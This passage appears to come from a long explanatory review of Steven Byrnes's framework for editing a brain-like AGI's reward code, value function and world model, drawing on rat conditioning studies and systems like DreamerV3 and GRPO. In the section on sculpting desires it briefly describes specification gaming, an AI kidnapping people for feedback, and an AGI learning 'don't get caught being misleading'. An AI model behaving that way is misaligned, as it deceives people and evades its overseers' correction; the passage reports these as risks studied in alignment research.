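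Byrnes's account of sympathy suggests in reply that a learned thought can trigger an innate rule without becoming part of it. In *Perils*, he imagines a supernatural being who offers his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of peaceful aliens, too far away for anybody ever to find out. He would refuse because the thought of their suffering is as immediately unpleasant to him as stubbing a toe, although the aliens have no faces, talk by gurgling and would set off none of the person detectors in his brainstem. The learned detector, which updates only when people are around, responds to the thought and triggers the innate rule, which contains nothing about aliens.

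Goals could work in the same way. One innate rule might give reward whenever the agent recognises that it has achieved its goal, leaving the learned parts to supply the goal and recognise success. The rule would be the same whether the goal was a mountain summit or a fractal. This wouldn't preserve everything the division was supposed to offer, because an engineer who read the rule would learn almost nothing about what the agent wanted.

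Another explanation needs no new rule. The students' value functions might give an image a good score as soon as the screen labels it as the goal, and the students could learn which key to press from the rise in that score, much as the cue came to excite the monkeys' dopamine neurons. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations because they measured only key presses and reaction times. Molinaro and Collins make no claim about which brain mechanisms their learning model corresponds to.

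Some of the disagreement is also about words. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) concludes that the reward function contains acquired rewards as well as innate ones. Part of the evidence comes from rats that learned to expect sugar water after a visual cue. When Parkinson and colleagues then made the sugar water sickening, the rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, so they apparently wanted the cue for its own sake. But Rigoli uses "reward function" for the numbers that a decision-maker attaches to imagined outcomes, which in Byrnes's terms is the value function. An innate rule that rewards sugar and a learned value for the cue would explain the rats' behavior.

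Nobody in this debate denies that some rewards are innate. Juechems and Summerfield accept that hunger and fatigue have dedicated mechanisms, with signals running from the hypothalamus to the dopamine neurons. Rigoli also counts social motives as innate, because very young children help others and seek closeness in every culture that researchers have studied. So sympathy could come from an innate rule even if most human ambitions don't.

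### The parts of systems that already exist

Engineers have already built agents with some of these parts, but divided them differently from Byrnes. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, a program that plays games and controls simulated robots. Its world model predicts both what will happen next and how much reward will come with it. A critic and an actor then learn from sequences generated by the world model, in which the rewards are also the world model's predictions.

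Language models learn from reward in a different way. In the method that *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes, the model writes a complete answer and an outside program, such as a unit test or a theorem prover, checks it. Critics are hard to train here, since it's difficult to predict from half a proof whether the whole will pass. Engineers therefore often use an algorithm called GRPO, which does without one. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did most to popularise it. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer counts for or against what produced it according to

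advantage = reward for this answer − average reward for all the answers

If two out of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25, so the correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the others get −0.25. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) notes that this average is an estimate of the value function, which is the model's expected score on that question. But the algorithm recalculates the average each time instead of storing it in a network. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

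| Part | DreamerV3 | Language model trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward code | The game or simulator, outside the agent | A checking program, outside the model |
| Learned copy of the reward | A predictor inside the world model | None |
| Value function | A critic network | An average over several answers, which the algorithm then discards |
| World model | Networks that encode what the agent sees and predict what comes next | No separate part |
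| Choice of action | An actor network | The language model itself |

Someone could edit the reward in DreamerV3 in two places. If they changed the scoring in the game, the agent would find out only by playing again, and its stored experiences would still contain the old scores. If they changed the reward predictor instead, the actor and critic would start training for the new reward although the game was the same. The predictor is part of the world model, so this would edit the reward and the world model at once. The critic would then learn from the new reward in imagined experience and from the old scores in stored experience, which counts for less (a weight of 0.3 against 1). Researchers have directly tested how quickly systems like this adapt to a new reward.

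The predictor also connects reward to the agent's concepts, since learning to predict reward can shape how the world model represents things. In an earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested this effect on 14 tasks. They blocked either the reward and value signals or the signal from reconstructing what the agent sees, so that the blocked signals no longer shaped these representations. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction signal. This suggests that DreamerV3's concepts come mainly from learning what the world looks like, much as Byrnes would expect, although reward has some influence on them. Its successor, Dreamer 4, also has a learned reward model, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that this model accurately recognises success even in imagined scenes.

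In a language model, editing the reward means changing the checking program, which affects only later training. A finished model runs without the checker, so it has no reward code to edit, and it usually has no critic either. Any kindness it shows people is in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar, and much of that kindness may never have come from reward. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competent behaviour to imitating what people write, though he warns that this could change as reinforcement learning plays a larger part. A new checker wouldn't remove kindness learned from text unless training on the new reward happened to wear it away.

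Some language models do have critics. For example, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) includes training runs with a separate critic that starts as a copy of the same base model. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) takes a critic from an ordinary training run on mathematical problems, freezes it, and uses its calibrated estimate of whether an answer is correct as the only reward from then on. The same frozen network also provides the baseline for judging answers and forecasts success on unfinished ones. Editing this network would therefore mean editing the reward code and the value function together.

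### Separate code and separate effects

These systems show that an agent can learn without the three-part division, but they don't show that the division is a bad design. None of the four challenges rules out a brain-like AGI with its reward rules in one file, its value function in one network and its world model in another. They do, however, undermine the assumption that editing one of these parts would affect only that part.

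The small agent's three parts are about as separate as they can be, since each is a single number kept in its own place. Their effects still mix, because the agent's score multiplies two of the numbers and learning keeps moving one of those two towards the third. An editor can change one number without editing the others, but can't predict the effect without knowing the others.

A language model has no separate place for beliefs, yet edits like the one that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome often leave related beliefs unchanged. So the number of separate parts in a system doesn't determine how far an edit spreads. Reading the source code would tell an editor where to make a change, but to find out how far it spreads, they would have to make it and watch the agent, both immediately and after further learning.

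## Does a change to the reward code alter existing desires at once?

Suppose a programmer sets the sympathy weight in an agent's reward code to 0 while the agent is working. If the agent has a separate predictor for each drive, which allows real-time steering, its sympathy would vanish immediately, whereas a single learned value would have to adjust through experience. The remaining questions are how long that adjustment takes, whether it ever finishes, and which arrangement animals and existing machines have.

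### How slow the slow case is

In the small agent with a single learned value, relief starts with a value of 1.0. Once sympathy pays 0, the learning rule becomes

new value = old value + 0.1 × (0 − old value) = 0.9 × old value

The agent has no way of knowing that its reward code has changed, so it helps the next stranger as usual, and the value it assigns to helping drops to 0.9. Helping three more people lowers the value to 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.66, still above the 0.6 for work. Helping a fifth lowers it to 0.59, so the agent doesn't help the sixth stranger. With half the learning rate, it would help ten people before stopping.

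Once the agent stops helping, the value stops falling too and stays at 0.59, because the agent no longer learns that relief brings no reward. On a quiet afternoon when work scores only 0.5, the agent helps strangers again, and does so twice before the value falls below 0.5. If it had nothing else worth doing, it would go on helping forever, because repeatedly multiplying the value by 0.9 never brings it to 0. A programmer who tested the agent only on busy days might conclude that its sympathy had gone.

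Reversing the rule doesn't solve this. If relief now gives a reward of −1, the value falls from 1.0 to 0.8, 0.62 and then 0.46 over three strangers, after which the agent stops helping. It still mildly likes the idea of a relieved person, although its reward code would now punish it for relieving someone. Watching other people get help could lower the value further, but only if the rule also applies to relief that the agent merely sees.

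### Salt-deprived rats

Experimenters can't rewrite a rat's hypothalamus, but they can put the rat into a bodily state in which its innate circuits reward something they used to punish. Salt deficiency is a good choice because laboratory rats have almost certainly never experienced it. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats tasted a salty solution, their dopamine neurons fired below their background rate. After a drug depleted the rats' sodium, the same neurons responded to salt even more strongly than they had to sugar.

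Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, used this reversal to test what rats had already learned. A metal lever slid out of the cage wall with a sound, and a tube then squirted a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A different lever came before sugar water, and a third before nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the 12 rats turned away from the salt lever whenever it appeared, and sometimes stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

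One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any salt or sugar. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached it and began to sniff and nibble it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although the solution had always tasted disgusting to them. Their interest in the other two levers didn't change. Five days later, with their sodium back to normal, the attraction was gone, even though the strong solution had tasted pleasant when they last had it, later on the test day.

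The small agent with one learned value couldn't have done this, because its value for the salt lever would have been well below 0 and would have risen only after new tastes of salt. Byrnes argued in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020) that the result rules out any agent that learns about its reward function only from past rewards. An agent that could run its real reward function on hypothetical cases could do what the rats did. The board-game program AlphaZero can run its reward function this way, but Byrnes doubted that a brain could, because its rewards depend on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and much else that it can't simply simulate for an imagined case.

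Byrnes proposed instead that a separate predictor, trained by signals from the taste buds, learns which concepts come before salt. An innate rule then rewards the expectation of salt whenever the body lacks it. Byrnes has since marked that post as containing many mistakes and replaced it with *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), but he kept this part of the explanation. The predictor's output is the same before and after the injection, and only the innate circuitry's response to that output changes.

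Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009). Leaving out the part about later events, it is

wanting = learned value + log κ

where κ is a number that depends on the state of the body. In the state in which the rat learned, κ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and a lever with a learned value of −1 stays at −1. If the lack of salt raises κ to 10, wanting rises to about 1.3. But κ can't rise for everything, or the rats would also have become keener on the sugar lever and the blank one. Something in the brain has to register that this particular lever means salt, and Byrnes's separate predictor would do that job. Robinson and Berridge likewise think the rats relied on a memory of the taste itself, since they had no memory of enjoying it.

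An injection differs from an edit, however, because the rule that makes salt attractive to a salt-deprived rat was already there, and the rats could presumably feel that something was different. Byrnes considers whether they might have been slightly short of salt now and then while growing up, and learned from their ordinary food that salty things are good at such times. He thinks this is less likely than his own explanation, but worth checking. An AGI whose source code had just changed would have no such feeling unless the programmers gave it one, so an immediate change in its desires would have to come through the separate predictors.

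### Thirsty rats and distant plans

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine got the opposite result with sugar water. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets, then tested them when they were thirsty but no longer hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more. So the rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they're thirsty, much as the small agent has to learn that relief no longer brings reward.

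Byrnes's 2024 essay tries to reconcile the two experiments by suggesting that the specialised predictors respond mainly to things that are about to happen, while the general value function can make a plan attractive many steps ahead. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as it withdrew, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap before they could drink. In a 1992 study by Balleine, rats that had learned to press a food lever while very hungry kept pressing it when full, but then mostly didn't open the flap to get the food. The smell of food at the flap might have explained this, but later work that varied the delay more carefully found the same pattern.

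Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon. He started to feel nauseous only when he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he put the watermelon in his mouth.

If sympathy works like this, an edit to it would act in two stages. The agent might immediately ignore a stranger standing in front of it but still intend to keep its promise to volunteer at a shelter next month, because a learned value supports plans that far ahead. When it arrived at the shelter, it would have no interest in going in. In January 2026 Byrnes added that some human predictors probably reach further than the watermelon story suggests, since a person who has gagged on watermelon can feel queasy just thinking about it. In a machine, how far each predictor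 reaches would depend on how the programmers built and trained it.

An immediate change can also push an agent towards the wrong action. In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and colleagues, a cage had salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half the rats, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself from time to time. For the other half, the lever opened the plain-water door, and the salt-water door opened by itself. When the researchers made the rats crave salt, the rats pressed the lever more, especially if they had tasted more salt water in training. But both groups pressed it equally often, although for one group it had only ever produced plain water. Byrnes argues that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which made whatever they thought of doing seem like a good idea, and the lever was an obvious thing to try. By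 the same reasoning, an agent whose sympathy weight had just gone up might become eager to do something whenever it saw an unhappy person, without any better idea of what would help.

### Devalued food and habits

An agent may also respond slowly because it isn't thinking about the outcome. Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test of this in the early 1980s. Rats learn to press a lever for food, and then the experimenter makes them ill after they eat that food away from the lever. The experimenter then disconnects the lever, so the rats can't learn anything new from pressing it. They press less than rats that still like the food. Pressing the lever never made them ill, so they seem to combine what they know about the lever with their new dislike of the food.

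Adams found in 1982 that long training removed this sensitivity. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed the lever less once the food had lost its appeal, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. Byrnes explains such habits as the result of value passing from a goal to the steps that lead to it. After enough trips to a shelf for candy, a person may walk to the shelf without thinking of candy.

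A habit could delay the edit's effect even in an agent with separate predictors. Suppose long practice has given the act of giving directions a value of 0.7, separate from the value of relief. Setting the sympathy weight to 0 removes relief's contribution immediately. But when a stranger asks the way, the agent thinks only of giving directions, which scores 0.7 against 0.6 for work. It helps and gets no reward, so the value falls to 0.63. It helps a second stranger, the value falls to 0.57, and it stops helping, whereas the agent with a single learned value helped five strangers.

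Habits are harder to induce in people, at least in the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five experiments had failed to show that longer training makes people insensitive to changes in an outcome's value. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015) suggests one reason. People can choose an action because it has been rewarding in the past, or they can predict its outcome and consider what that outcome is worth to them now. Those who rely more on prediction are less prone to habits. A capable AGI would presumably plan this way most of the time. Still, a few laboratory sessions provide very little practice compared with years of driving the same route home, and an AGI that helped thousands of people a day might get enough practice to form habits.

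People can also respond to a change they have only heard about. In *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* (2026), telling participants that a strong shock would return, or reattaching the electrode, immediately increased their startle and skin responses to a warning cue, before they experienced the cue and the shock together again. In two of the experiments their responses to a safe cue also rose, so some of the increase was probably general nervousness. The participants had already felt the shock, whereas Byrnes has only read about cocaine. So an announcement may revive an earlier reaction, but this doesn't show that it could create a new one. Telling the small agent that relief is no longer rewarded might make no difference, since it doesn't choose by predicting reward.

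### Changed payoffs and changed routes

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues used a type of experiment that separates a change in reward from a change in what leads to what. As *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes it, participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward. For example, a cat leads to a tree and then a boat, which gives a reward of 10, while a dog leads to a lamp and then a drum, which gives a reward of 1.

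Next, participants see only the later part of each sequence, with one change. In the reward version, the boat now pays 1 and the drum pays 10. In the route version, the payments stay the same, but the tree now leads to the drum and the lamp to the boat. Finally, participants choose whether to start with the cat or the dog. Either change makes the dog the better choice, but they haven't seen the cat or the dog since the change.

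Momennejad and colleagues found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed routes. One explanation is that people store a summary of where each starting point ends up, and keep the current worth of each ending separately. They then calculate

value of a start = sum over later pictures of (how often the start leads there × what it pays now)

If a person has stored "the cat leads to the boat" and the boat's payment drops to 1, the cat's value immediately drops to 1 as well. If the route changes instead, the stored summary is out of date. The boat still pays 10, so the cat still seems worth 10 and the person makes the wrong choice.

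This experiment suggests that desires would respond quickly to a reward edit, but the participants saw the new payments for themselves. The researchers changed what a picture was worth in a game and did not change the innate rewards that make people want to win.

AI researchers have built systems on the same principle. A *behavioral foundation model* trains in an environment without receiving any reward, then produces a policy when given a reward function. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) writes a policy's value as Q = Mr, where M records which future states the policy leads to and r is the reward in each. Changing r changes Q but not M. According to *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system has already trained a policy for each possible weighting of the features it uses to describe states. Given samples of a new reward,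 it finds the closest weighting by linear regression and switches to the matching policy, with no further training.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that this gives the best behaviour if the features can express the new reward exactly. Otherwise, the edit could go wrong. Suppose the small agent's only relevant feature is "a person is relieved", and a programmer edits the reward code to give 1 when a colleague is relieved and 0 when a stranger is. If half of the samples are colleagues, the best fit is 0.5 for everybody. Helping then scores less than work, so the agent immediately stops helping colleagues as well as strangers. If three quarters of the samples are colleagues, the fit is 0.75, and the agent goes on helping strangers. In both cases the edit takes effect at once, but the agent doesn't distinguish colleagues from strangers as the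 programmer intended.

### Machines that remember the old reward

Most agents with a world model do learn from reward as they go, and a reward they have already learned can be hard to displace. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) tested this with two goals, one with a reward of 4 and the other 2. Once an agent had learned to head for the better goal from almost anywhere, that goal's reward fell to 1. The agent was not told of the change, and it now trained only in a small zone around that goal, which it couldn't leave. The researchers then tested whether it would head for the other goal when it started elsewhere. The small agent would face a similar test if it learned that relief no longer brought reward while it was dealing only with colleagues, and then met a stranger.

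Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, on this task using a simulated arm that reached for targets. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted to the change. An earlier study had found the same for MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model. PlaNet and DreamerV2 train their world models on a large store of past experience, which was still full of the old reward. When the researchers emptied the store as the reward changed and refilled it with some random behaviour, the agents learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else.

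Simpler agents in a grid of squares failed for other reasons. One updated the value only of the square it was on, so the values of squares further away never reflected the change. Another had learned to predict two steps ahead assuming it would keep behaving as before. An agent without a world model scored better than either because it kept walking to the old goal and collecting a reward of 1, while the other two mostly went back and forth and earned nothing. But a very similar planner, which predicted one step at a time and updated the values of randomly chosen squares, adapted fully. So a world model isn't enough to make an agent respond to a new reward.

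Researchers have since largely solved the memory problem on tasks of this size. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed how the store discards experiences. When a new experience arrives from a part of the environment that already has plenty in the store, the store drops the oldest one from that part. With this change, PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted. Without it, a DreamerV2 agent with a large store came to predict a reward of about 2.5 at the goal that now gave 1. This was more than the reward of 2 at the other goal, so the agent had no reason to switch.

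In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) got the same kinds of agent to adapt by giving them separate models for different parts of the environment and updating only the models that had become wrong. They also proposed harder versions of the test, with noisy rewards and slippery ground around the changed goal.

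These are still small problems. In the simulated arm task, the goal is about 25 actions away on average, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that their method may not be enough for harder tasks. Work on larger systems has mostly studied changes to things other than the reward. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the real world and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how it drove. It leaves changes to the reward for future work. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) still treats out-of-date values as a problem for agents that store a value for each action and don't plan, one that needs a special mechanism to detect the change.

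### What decides the speed

How soon an edit changes behavior seems to depend on where the effects of the old reward are stored. If each drive has its own predictor, the edit changes the next choice, as long as the edited drive's predictor responds to the thought being considered.

Planning ahead helps an agent adjust to a new reward faster only if it uses that reward to judge the outcomes it imagines. An agent that could run its actual reward code on imagined outcomes would change its plans immediately. Most existing agents use a learned copy of that code, which takes time to update, and some copies had not caught up when the experiments ended. If the agent has stored a value for the act itself, planning doesn't change that value, and only acting and getting no reward will lower it.

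A brain-like AGI would probably have all of these. If its sympathy were edited, its reactions to people in front of it would change first. Its habits and long-term plans would change later, at a pace that depended on how often it acted on them. This is an inference from studies of salt, sugar water and simulated arms, and nobody has tested it on a social drive.

An experimenter could test this with the loneliness neurons in mice. The experimenter would raise mice that have always had company and teach them that a sound means a sister is about to appear. A lever on the far side of the cage would also open a door to her. Then the experimenter would switch on the loneliness neurons for the first time, with no sister there. If the mice rushed towards the sound the first time they heard it with the neurons on, a change in an innate signal would have altered a learned social desire without new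 learning. If they pressed the lever more often only after meeting a sister with the neurons on, the desire to press it, which is further removed from the reunion, would depend on a slowly learned value.

The test is simpler for machines, because an engineer can switch learning off. They could train an agent, switch off its learning, change one weight in its reward code and give it the same choices as before. Any difference in its behaviour would have to come from how its parts connect. They could then switch learning back on and count how many strangers the agent helps before it stops helping.

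## Does an edit to the learned parts last if the reward code stays the same?

If an editor sets the small agent's value for relief to 0 and leaves the reward code alone, the agent stops helping at once. The code still gives a reward of 1 whenever a person is relieved, and the agent could relearn the old value from that reward. But it now keeps working instead of helping, so it never gets the reward. Left to its own choices, it could ignore strangers indefinitely.

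Suppose its operator orders it to help anybody who asks. The value rises as it would in an agent that had never experienced relief, reaching 0.57 after eight strangers and 0.61 after nine. If the operator withdraws the order after the eighth stranger, the agent goes back to ignoring people. If the operator withdraws it after the ninth, the agent will help the tenth by choice, and every stranger after that will bring the value closer to 1.

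An agent can also come across relief without being ordered to help. Programs that learn by trial and error usually take a random action now and then. If this agent randomly helped one stranger in twenty, it would undo the edit after meeting about 180 strangers. If the reward rule also covers relief that the agent only sees, watching nine passers-by help somebody would be enough. To remove sympathy permanently, an editor would have to control what the agent tried and saw, or edit the reward code as well.

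### Planted desires wear off

An agent that has lost a desire stays away from the experiences that would restore it, but an agent with an added desire seeks out the experiences that weaken it. Suppose the editor gives the agent a liking for feeding pigeons, with a value of 1.0, but the reward code gives no reward for it. The agent goes back to work after five feedings, just as it stopped helping strangers once sympathy no longer produced reward. Raising the starting value to 10 doesn't help much, since the agent would still stop after 27 feedings.

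Byrnes's plan to give an AGI a desire for human flourishing by editing its critic would face this problem. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he says the programmers would have to switch off the learning of desires after the edit or, more realistically, patch it so that the planted desire never fades and no other desire becomes comparably strong.

The second condition matters because the reward code keeps creating other desires. Suppose a patch holds the value of feeding pigeons at 2.0, but the code gives a reward of 3 for praise. The value of praise passes 2.0 at the eleventh compliment, and from then on the agent would rather be praised than feed pigeons, although it values feeding pigeons as much as before.

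Such a patch might make the agent less competent. Byrnes thinks that an agent can plan ahead without changing its desires, but that habits depend on learned desires. He suggests letting the agent acquire whatever desires its habits need, as long as they are too weak to outweigh the planted one.

### Edited concepts meet a different correction

Failed predictions, rather than reward, correct an edited prediction in the world model, and the agent can encounter them without helping anybody. Suppose the editor leaves the agent's value for relief at 1.0 but makes it believe that directions bring relief only a fifth of the time. The agent ignores strangers, but it still sees other people give directions successfully. If each success closes a tenth of the gap between its belief and what it saw, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.62 after seven sightings, and the agent starts helping again.

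Programmers couldn't protect this edit by switching off learning, because an AGI has to keep learning about the world. Editing a concept's boundary would probably last longer, since it causes fewer wrong predictions.

### Too much shaping and too little

Byrnes calls the effect of reward on desires "sculpting", and he sees dangers in both continuing it and stopping it. Continued sculpting can produce an agent like the AI that kidnaps people for their feedback. He calls this *specification gaming*, which means following a rule as written in a way its author never wanted. He compares the pull towards it to a river that "wants to flow into the sea", and warns programmers that the learning algorithm may find a way around whatever they build to prevent this.

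The simplest remedy is to switch off the learning of desires after a fixed time. Engineers do something similar, called early stopping, when a statistical model starts to fit the noise in its data. This works if the model learns the true pattern before the noise, but Byrnes doubts that an AGI would learn good motives before bad ones. If programmers want it to learn "don't be misleading", it could instead learn "don't get caught being misleading", which isn't obviously more complicated, since both require a model of what the other person believes. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn the wrong one first, because people get visibly annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, so stopping early would preserve it.

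He therefore prefers to block only some updates. He thinks the brain does this too. For example, its learned detector for other people stops learning when no one else is present.

One problem with blocking updates is that the desires the agent keeps may depend on details of its training or even on a random number. If an agent simply maximises reward, engineers can at least read the reward code and work out which strategies it would favour. Byrnes considers this dependence a minor problem.

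He is more worried that the concepts behind the desires will keep changing, most drastically in an ontological shift. A concept can also fail in a situation that fits only part of it. For example, it is unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith is helpful. An agent whose desire for helpfulness no longer learns from reward still has to decide whether such cases count as helpful, and nobody knows in advance what it will decide.

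Beren Millidge doubts that this is so different from what people do. In a comment on the essay, Millidge points out that Anthropic's Claude models already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions they got from some mixture of human writing and later training. Byrnes had already answered a similar objection, that language models can judge strange futures perfectly well. He argues that these futures aren't new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. If he is right, the disagreement will be hard to settle by asking models questions, because most scenarios people can think of already resemble something in the training text.

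Another possibility is to plant a desire for something so precisely defined that new knowledge couldn't make it ambiguous. Byrnes associates this idea with the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen and doesn't think it is obviously doomed. But the concept would have to stay precise in any future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and be useful for protecting the world from other dangerous AIs. He doesn't know of any concept that meets all three conditions.

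### The updating dilemma

Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* restates the problem as the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose an AGI learns its gut reactions from a system that labels things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest. If the AGI keeps learning from new labels, it eventually runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once somebody optimises for it. For instance, new technologies could create situations where the labels no longer match what the programmers meant. If the AGI stops learning from labels, its reactions stay tied to an old understanding of the world, and the labels it learned from gradually lose their original meaning.

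Byrnes would prefer to build sympathy by finding the concepts of human emotion in an AGI's world model and labeling them. The dilemma also affects this method, because the programmers would have to decide whether to keep updating the labels as the AGI's concepts changed.

Byrnes says he kept switching between two approaches, because each ran into one side of the dilemma. He now thinks both sides are unavoidable, since they apply to the future of human values even if nobody ever builds an AGI. If he has to choose, he mostly favours letting the AGI keep learning, as people do. He hopes it would use foresight to protect the values that matter to it. He would also have it work on the problem before anybody deployed radical new technology, which would postpone some of the trouble. But philosophical thinking alone could change the AGI's concepts a great deal.

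If programmers follow this advice, their edits to an agent's desires will tend to wear off wherever the reward code conflicts with them and the agent gets the relevant experience. That is a strong reason to put most of the effort into the reward code. Planting a desire would still help give the agent a good start or keep it out of situations where it would learn something bad.

In the *Notes*, Byrnes also says he was mistaken in 2025 to associate blocked updates with kindness. He now thinks kindness depends on a reward that responds to the right thing, such as the belief that somebody is happy, and that blocking updates by itself leads to "things like phobias and risk aversion".

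He is less sure whether kindness can last without occasional correction from other people. He imagines a pessimist arguing that people go badly wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power. An optimist replies that Lee Kuan Yew held great power in Singapore for thirty years and stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist adds that, if people do need this contact with others, programmers might find the setting responsible and change it in a machine. One leader's example doesn't settle much, but engineers could test the suggestion about the setting.

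### Reactions that supply their own evidence

A learned reaction can survive a lot of contrary experience. Someone with a spider phobia may see harmless garden spiders for years without becoming any calmer. On Byrnes's account, this is because nothing in the brain independently signals that the alarm is unwarranted. A learned predictor predicts alarm, the innate circuitry follows the prediction and produces alarm, and the prediction then seems to have been correct.

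In *Perils*, Byrnes links this to what the writer Scott Alexander called "trapped priors" in 2021. A *prior* is what someone expects before seeing the evidence, and it is trapped if it shapes the experience that should correct it. For example, someone terrified of dogs will find an hour in a room with a calm one terrifying, and may leave more afraid than before.

How quickly a reaction fades depends on how far the innate circuitry defers to the prediction. A simple version is

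signal = d × prediction + (1 − d) × evidence

where d runs from 0, for no deference, to 1, for complete deference. Suppose the predicted alarm at a spider starts at 1.0 and the evidence is 0, because the spider does nothing. With the small agent's learning rate, the results are

| Deference (d) | Fall in the prediction at each meeting | Meetings until it has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 7 |
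| 0.9 | 1% | 69 |
| 1 | None | Never |

The small agent recovered its sympathy after nine occasions because its reward code detects relief independently and always gives a reward of 1. If the code instead based the reward entirely on the learned value of relief, the reward would be 0 after the edit. The agent could then help a thousand people under orders without recovering its sympathy, even though nobody had changed the reward code.

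Byrnes's proposed sympathy circuit gets information about how another person feels only through a learned predictor. Editing that predictor would also change the reward signal. On his account, the predictor learns while the agent is attending to its own body, so helping other people wouldn't directly correct it. A change to sympathy might therefore last longer than a change to a liking for food, which signals from the taste buds can correct at every meal.

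Byrnes says that the predictor behind a trapped reaction may not update even after thousands of repetitions, but that carefully designed exposure therapy can sometimes change it.

### Fears that return after extinction

Even when a learned reaction fades, the learning behind it may remain. In some experiments, psychologists repeatedly follow a signal, such as a tone, with an electric shock until an animal fears the signal. They then present the signal without the shock until the fear disappears, which they call *extinction*. *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002) reviews evidence that extinction doesn't erase the original learning.

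Bouton and Swartzentruber (1989) taught animals to fear a signal in one setting, using 8 trials with shock. They then gave the animals 84 extinction trials, in which the signal came without shock, in a different setting. The animals stopped showing fear after about 20 of these trials, but the signal frightened them again when they returned to the first setting. Other researchers found that fear could return after more than 160 extinction trials, and that 100 trials were no better than 20 at preventing its return.

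Learned desires can return in the same way. Crombag and Shaham trained rats for 10 sessions to press a lever for a mixture of heroin and cocaine, then gave them 20 sessions in which the lever did nothing. Some rats had those 20 sessions in a different place. When they returned to the original place, they pressed the lever about as often as they had when the drug first stopped, although they still got no drug.

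Extinguished fear can also come back with time, or after the animal receives a shock without the signal. The animal has learned both that the signal means a shock and that it doesn't, and the surroundings affect which of the two it remembers. Bouton compares the signal to the word "Fire!", whose meaning depends on whether someone shouts it in a cinema or at a shooting range.

Evidence from relearning is less consistent. Animals often relearn an extinguished reaction faster than they first learned it, as one would expect if the original learning had survived. But after many extinction trials, they sometimes take longer to relearn it than they took to learn it, even when other tests show that the original learning is still there.

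The evidence in people is also inconsistent. Anderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, reviewed 242 articles that tested whether fear returns after a delay, usually of about a day. They found differences between people with post-traumatic stress disorder and healthy people, but mixed results for people with anxiety. The studies differed too much in method and purpose to combine into one estimate.

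The small agent's learning rule has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a standard model of conditioning. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, the model's main weakness is its prediction that extinction will erase what the animal learned. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, reply that the model predicts this only if it leaves out the animal's surroundings.

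Suppose the agent with the planted liking for pigeons feeds them in the yard outside its workplace. The thought of doing so contains two concepts, pigeons and the yard, whose values start at 1.0 and 0. The thought's score is the sum of these values. Feeding the pigeons brings no reward, so each time the rule lowers both values by a tenth of the score.

| Unrewarded feedings in the yard | Value of pigeons | Value of the yard | Score for feeding in the yard | Score for feeding in a park |
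|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
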